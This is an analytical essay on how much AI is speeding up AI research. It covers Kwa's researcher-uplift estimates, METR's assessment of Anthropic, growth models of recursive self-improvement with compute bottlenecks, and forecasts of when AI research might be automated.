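In July 2026, Kwa tried to calculate researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code, without relying on anyone's impressions. Kwa presents the argument as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree. The simplest version treats research output Y as a combination of code c and everything else o, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

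Y = c^β × o^(1 − β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and the rest stays the same, the uplift is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. In reality, extra code may be nearly useless without more thinking, as a left shoe is without a right one, or it may replace other work easily. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that the two kinds of work need each other, a high σ means that one can replace the other, and the simple formula corresponds to σ = 1. For other values,

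U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where g is how many times as much code a researcher produces per hour of coding. Anthropic doesn't publish g. Kwa works it out from M, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way, so that M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time spent on coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
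| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from top to bottom. If code and other work complement each other, researchers would have spent less time coding as it became faster, so an eightfold rise in code means that coding sped up enormously and freed a lot of time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they would have spent nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise. The agreement is partly luck, because the effect of σ near 1 cancels out when M is about 7.4, which is close to 8.

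The observed rise also rules out the most pessimistic case, σ = 0, in which extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers would gain only the half of their time that they used to spend on it. They could then double their other work and use twice as much code, but not eight times as much. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they would imply that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding.

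AI probably speeds up routine code more than code that an expensive experiment depends on. When Kwa accounted for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

### Objections to the calculation

The weakest point is the assumption that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and they wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Adjusting for the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 times, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa replies that code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so wordiness probably can't explain most of the later rise.

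Researchers may also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's statistics for a single check. If AI lets researchers write such code 25 times as fast, it is worth writing even when it is only a twenty-fifth as valuable as ordinary code. The model already allows for some of this, because each extra line counts for less than the one before. But it assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly, and Kwa accepts that they may write more code because it has become fun.

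Kwa's result is more sensitive to β than to σ. The value of 0.5 for β is roughly the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable, and Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2, and with a quarter it gives 1.7. The eightfold rise is also an average over everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, some of whom probably spent more of their time coding than a typical researcher did.

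The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa takes these errors into account and gives a central estimate of about 2.5. An uplift somewhat below 2 is also plausible if the extra code is wordy or coding took less than half of the time. The figures would be hard to explain if there were no uplift.

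Even a correct value for researcher uplift isn't the speed-up of AI research, because experiments also need computing. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed-up could be roughly

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

With the same amount of computing power, an uplift of 2.5 would then speed up research by a factor of 1.7, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's estimate can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

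### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

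On November 5, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the factor was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump in scores with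 Mythos Preview, raised nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic's models do especially well on the company's internal benchmarks.

The same analysis suggested that Mythos Preview may simply have used more compute than the trend would predict. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the overall acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by 20% without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

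A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger researcher uplift. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Models improve because companies find better methods and train with more computing power. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, tripling that rate without extra experiments takes a researcher uplift of 3², or 9.

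Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets an uplift of 4 to 9, or perhaps 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12. But the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. With METR's low figure of 1.3, methods would have to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.6. With the high figure of 3, the uplift would have to be 25. The calculation is therefore too imprecise to distinguish Cotra's 10 from Kwa's 2.5 of a few months earlier.

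### What readers can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to publish its main conclusions about risk. The assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

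The scores of released models, which readers can compare, make a weaker case on their own. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Readers can't test those models, and the redactions also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

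Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. Its August 2026 Risk Report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, Benzinga (2026) reported, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further progress. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher factor plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

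METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

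By November, METR had seen benchmark scores, compute records and staffing data, which provide evidence a survey can't. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's February argument, even though readers can check only a small part of the evidence. The assessment covers one company, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents do best. A second outside team with the same access to Anthropic, or a similar assessment of OpenAI, would show how much the result depends on METR's choices.

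## Estimating the pace of recursive improvement

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. If that is right, the pace could keep rising because better models do better research, settle at the new level, or fall back to the old one as good ideas become harder to find. An economic model of research covers all three cases, and people who disagree about recursive self-improvement mostly disagree about the values of a few of its parameters.

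### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, and doubling it halves the computing needed for the same result. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and a lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, each doubling of A takes the same effort as the last when β is 0, and twice as much when β is 1. The constant c only sets the units.

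When λ is 1, solving the equation shows that A grows in proportion to S^(1/β), where S is all the research effort so far. Doubling S therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β). For other values of λ, the same rule holds during steady growth with the exponent

r = λ / β

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

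A^(λ − β)

which rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. Progress accelerates by itself if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. In the paper's model, an intelligence explosion doesn't occur if r is below 1, even when AI does all the work. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

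### One case above the threshold and one below

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same equation and starts from an estimate that better software currently halves the computing needed for training every 4.5 months. If λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
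|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Third | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Fourth | 1.6 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Fifth | 1.1 | 4.5 | 72 |

A 32-fold improvement takes about 13 months in the first case and almost 12 years in the last. With r at 2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 15 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point, for example because the software was approaching the best that the hardware allows.

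The calculation is simplest if AI researchers only come to need less compute to run, because doubling their efficiency then doubles the number that can run on the same chips. If more efficient training instead produces a smarter AI on the same chips, someone has to estimate how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth, and nobody knows how to do that well.

### When part of the work stays slow

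AI has not yet automated all of research, and the work it can't speed up limits how much faster research as a whole can go. Suppose that work is 30% of the total. If AI makes the other 70% ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7, times as fast. Making that 70% a hundred times as fast raises the overall speedup to about 3.26, and even making it infinitely fast would raise it only to 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

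In the growth model, a speed-up that stops there is a one-off gain. Research effort rises by a factor of 3.3, and software improves faster for a while. But the easier ideas run out sooner, and growth gradually returns to the rate that the growth of staff and computing can sustain. Software ends up 3.3^r times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If r is 1 and efficiency normally triples every year, this is a permanent lead of about 13 months.

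However, the slow part can shrink. If a later model reduces it from 30% to 10%, the maximum speedup rises from 3.3 times to 10 times. A series of such steps could look like continuous acceleration until only the work that AI couldn't do was left.

### Computing as a second input

Researchers also need computing for their experiments, and AI doesn't create more chips by thinking faster. A common way to add this to the model is to replace E with a combination of computing K and labour L:

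E = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the measure Kwa used for code and other work. When σ is high, labour can replace computing, for instance because better researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. When it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for GPUs. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and computing stays the same, with γ at 0.5.

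| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The third row matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs makes software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 12 days. Whenever σ is below 1, computing power limits research effort, but that limit can be anywhere from very low to very high.

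The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and γ is 0.5, r has to exceed 2, because doubling the labour no longer doubles research effort. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

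### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first result was 2.58, which means that companies use 2.58% more computing per employee when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. This implies that computing and labour can easily replace each other.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations. It assumes that useful experiments must be near the size of the newest models, and so need more computing power every year. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

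The results conflict because, relative to a researcher's salary, the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Operations became much cheaper, and companies bought many more of them per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because models grew so quickly, but companies kept paying for them, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

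The data aren't sufficient to choose between the two estimates. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

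The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If small experiments are informative enough, better software eases the shortage of compute, because a method that halves the compute needed for training lets researchers run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Both inputs then grow with A, and the threshold returns to r = 1 whatever σ is. But if companies use the saved compute to train more capable models, and experiments have to grow with those models, the number of experiments stays the same. Gains that appear only at larger scale make this second case more likely.

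### How close AI was to the threshold in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when models improve, regardless of the mix of labour and computing, which avoids having to estimate σ. Software efficiency had been tripling every year, and they assume that research inputs had too, so they set r to ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. A doubling of software efficiency must then at least double research effort.

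They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Anthropic based its AECI. Doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. For a 4.5-point gain to double research effort, each point has to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

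The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points works out to 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by about 50%, which isn't enough to keep the acceleration going.

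But the gap between the observed 9% and the 15% threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows at the frontier range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining alone, to tenfold, for all of training. At 2.5-fold, r would be 0.83 and the threshold would rise to about 18%. At tenfold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. If the true uplift is Kwa's 2.5 instead of 4, the observed figure falls to 6%, below even the 7% threshold. Researcher uplift also overstates the effect on research effort, because part of that effort is computing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would make r smaller.

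The average also does not show a change over time. In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher reported a twofold uplift from Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, in the spring, the geometric mean of the researchers' answers was about fourfold. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates the gap between the two models at roughly six months of normal progress on Anthropic's version of the index. Normal progress is about one point a month, so uplift doubled over roughly six points, or 12% per point. METR's randomized trial gave good reason to distrust self-reports like these, but if the researchers exaggerated by the same factor both times, the exaggeration would cancel out of the comparison.

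In a METR note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who worked on the paper, call its calibration very loose. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because the company's staff and computing were growing at the same time, and a self-sustaining acceleration would continue without that growth.

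### Forethought's case for a software-driven acceleration

The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed argument that r could be high enough. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their simulation when AI can do all AI research, and hold the computing power for experiments constant. The result depends on four estimates: how much full automation initially speeds up progress, the value of r, how much duplicated work reduces the benefit of adding researchers, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

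The last of these, how much further software can improve, determines how much an acceleration would matter. If r is 2 but software can improve only another 32-fold, everything in the table's first column happens and progress stops after about 13 months. If software can improve a millionfold, most of the progress is still to come at that point. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

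Forethought's argument depends on gains that compound. A new kernel or a better schedule contributes to compounding only if it leads to AI researchers who find the next improvement sooner, and a kernel that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can at most double in speed. The most useful evidence for the argument would be a company whose software progress sped up while its computing for experiments stayed flat. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half the expert's GPU time, which is a small example of skill replacing computing. The argument would be weaker if progress slowed whenever the supply of new chips slowed, no matter how many agents a company ran.

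### Epoch AI's call for experiments

Epoch AI mainly questions the quality of the evidence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find suggestive signs that r is above 1 in several areas of AI, but the estimates are so uncertain that they also allow values below 1. This is partly because research effort is hard to measure. Counting one company's staff and chips leaves out ideas it took from universities and competitors, and counting papers misses ideas from other fields.

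Cunningham and colleagues want companies to run experiments instead of fitting models to old data. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling labour would give little information about σ. With γ at 0.5, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58. Few managers could estimate the effect accurately enough to distinguish the two, and a real experiment would need many teams to detect the difference. With ten times the labour, the factors are 1.8 and 4.6. A company could run that trial with ten times as many agents, though few could hire ten times as many people.

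Even a good experiment might not predict what happens after full automation. As long as people do part of the work, adding agents will bring diminishing returns because the people become the bottleneck. An experiment in 2026 could therefore find a low limit on gains that later disappears. Ho and Whitfill's position doesn't depend on whether gains compound, since the experiments would measure that. Their position would be weaker if the existing estimates of r began to agree when researchers used better data.

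### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham of METR and Manish Shetty developed the apple-picking model, which METR used to explain why agents in the speedrun made quick progress and then stalled. Once agents have found the improvements their language model is capable of finding, running more agents achieves little, so a sensible company spends on agents first and then goes back to paying people.

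The apple-picking model implies a one-off gain for each new generation of language model. Suppose that a training recipe has many possible improvements of 1% each and that the current language model can reach 20 of them. Together they make training 1.22 times as efficient. If this helps to build a model that reaches another 10, the next reaches another 5, and the number keeps halving, the total is at most 40 improvements, or a factor of 1.49. If each new model instead reaches more improvements than the last, the gains compound. The apple-picking model therefore allows acceleration through better language models, but not through more copies of the same one. People also bring new improvements within reach when they invent something, such as Muon, that agents can then tune.

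In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated, on a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents could advance a well-studied problem by about as much as a month of professional work before their progress stalled. Claude Fable 5's long speedrun only partly fits this pattern. The agent made half of its total gain on the first of nearly nine days, so returns diminished, but it was still finding improvements a week later.

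Long runs that stop improving would support the model, as would second runs that only rediscover what the first one found. The model would be less plausible if ten agents achieved close to ten times as much as one, or if agents regularly produced methods that let other agents make new improvements.

### Human and organizational limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects on society more than its capabilities do. They contrast this view with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

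This is a claim about society, and it could be true even if AI research accelerated sharply. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, could accelerate without broad ones, which raise economic output. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

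In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay on the shadow evaluations, Kapoor, Narayanan and others expect agents to speed up work with a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to cause explosive progress. If many other research bottlenecks remain, even speeding up such work a hundredfold changes the overall pace only slightly. They also expect some bottlenecks to appear only after others have gone. For example, few people worried about the power supply of data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the centres.

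This argument holds only if the gains from scored work remain one-off. More papers like the two that the original authors rejected would support it, as would a company whose benchmark scores rose quickly while its products hardly improved. The argument would be much weaker if later agents passed shadow evaluations, or if companies trained models with good research judgment just by rewarding them on tasks with clear scores.

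Organizations can also slow AI research directly, because computing costs money. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and this loop could make AI progress accelerate even if the software loop alone is too weak to do so. But it depends on customers, power companies and local governments. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

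### Extrapolated dates

Another way to estimate the pace is to extend recent trends. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought the signs of acceleration were real but inconclusive. The AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models of AI development, roughly agreed with Greenblatt that AI made researchers' labour about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimated that this made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He expected something like an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated.

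By November, Todd had moved his forecast dates earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data on how much research its models do, and adds that the measured speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. METR's *Notes* list a much later date, from Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model.

| Forecast made | By | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
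| August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters in a METR study | 20% and 8% chance that effective computing grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| February 2026 | Kwa's simplified model | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | AI Futures Project's default model | Takeoff about two years later |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor |
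| November 2026 | Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year |

The 2027 and 2032 forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. An AI can lead most projects long before it does 99% of the work. Kwa's model also predates Mythos Preview and everything METR learned at Anthropic, so the more recent forecasts deserve more weight.

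Todd's November dates depend on the share of research done by AI continuing to rise at its recent rate. They don't require compounding gains, because a company could automate its research by spending more on computing each year. The forecast is weakest for the last few per cent of the work, which probably consist of the judgment that agents have been slowest to learn. Those last few per cent also matter most, because going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

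The first date, mid-2027, is soon enough to test. If Claude directs most of Anthropic's research by then and the company's models are improving four or five times as fast as in 2024, the extrapolation will have been correct and a strong feedback loop will be hard to deny. If Claude directs the research but the pace is only about double that of 2024, the automation forecast will have been correct, and limited computing power or the growing difficulty of finding ideas will more likely explain why progress didn't speed up further.
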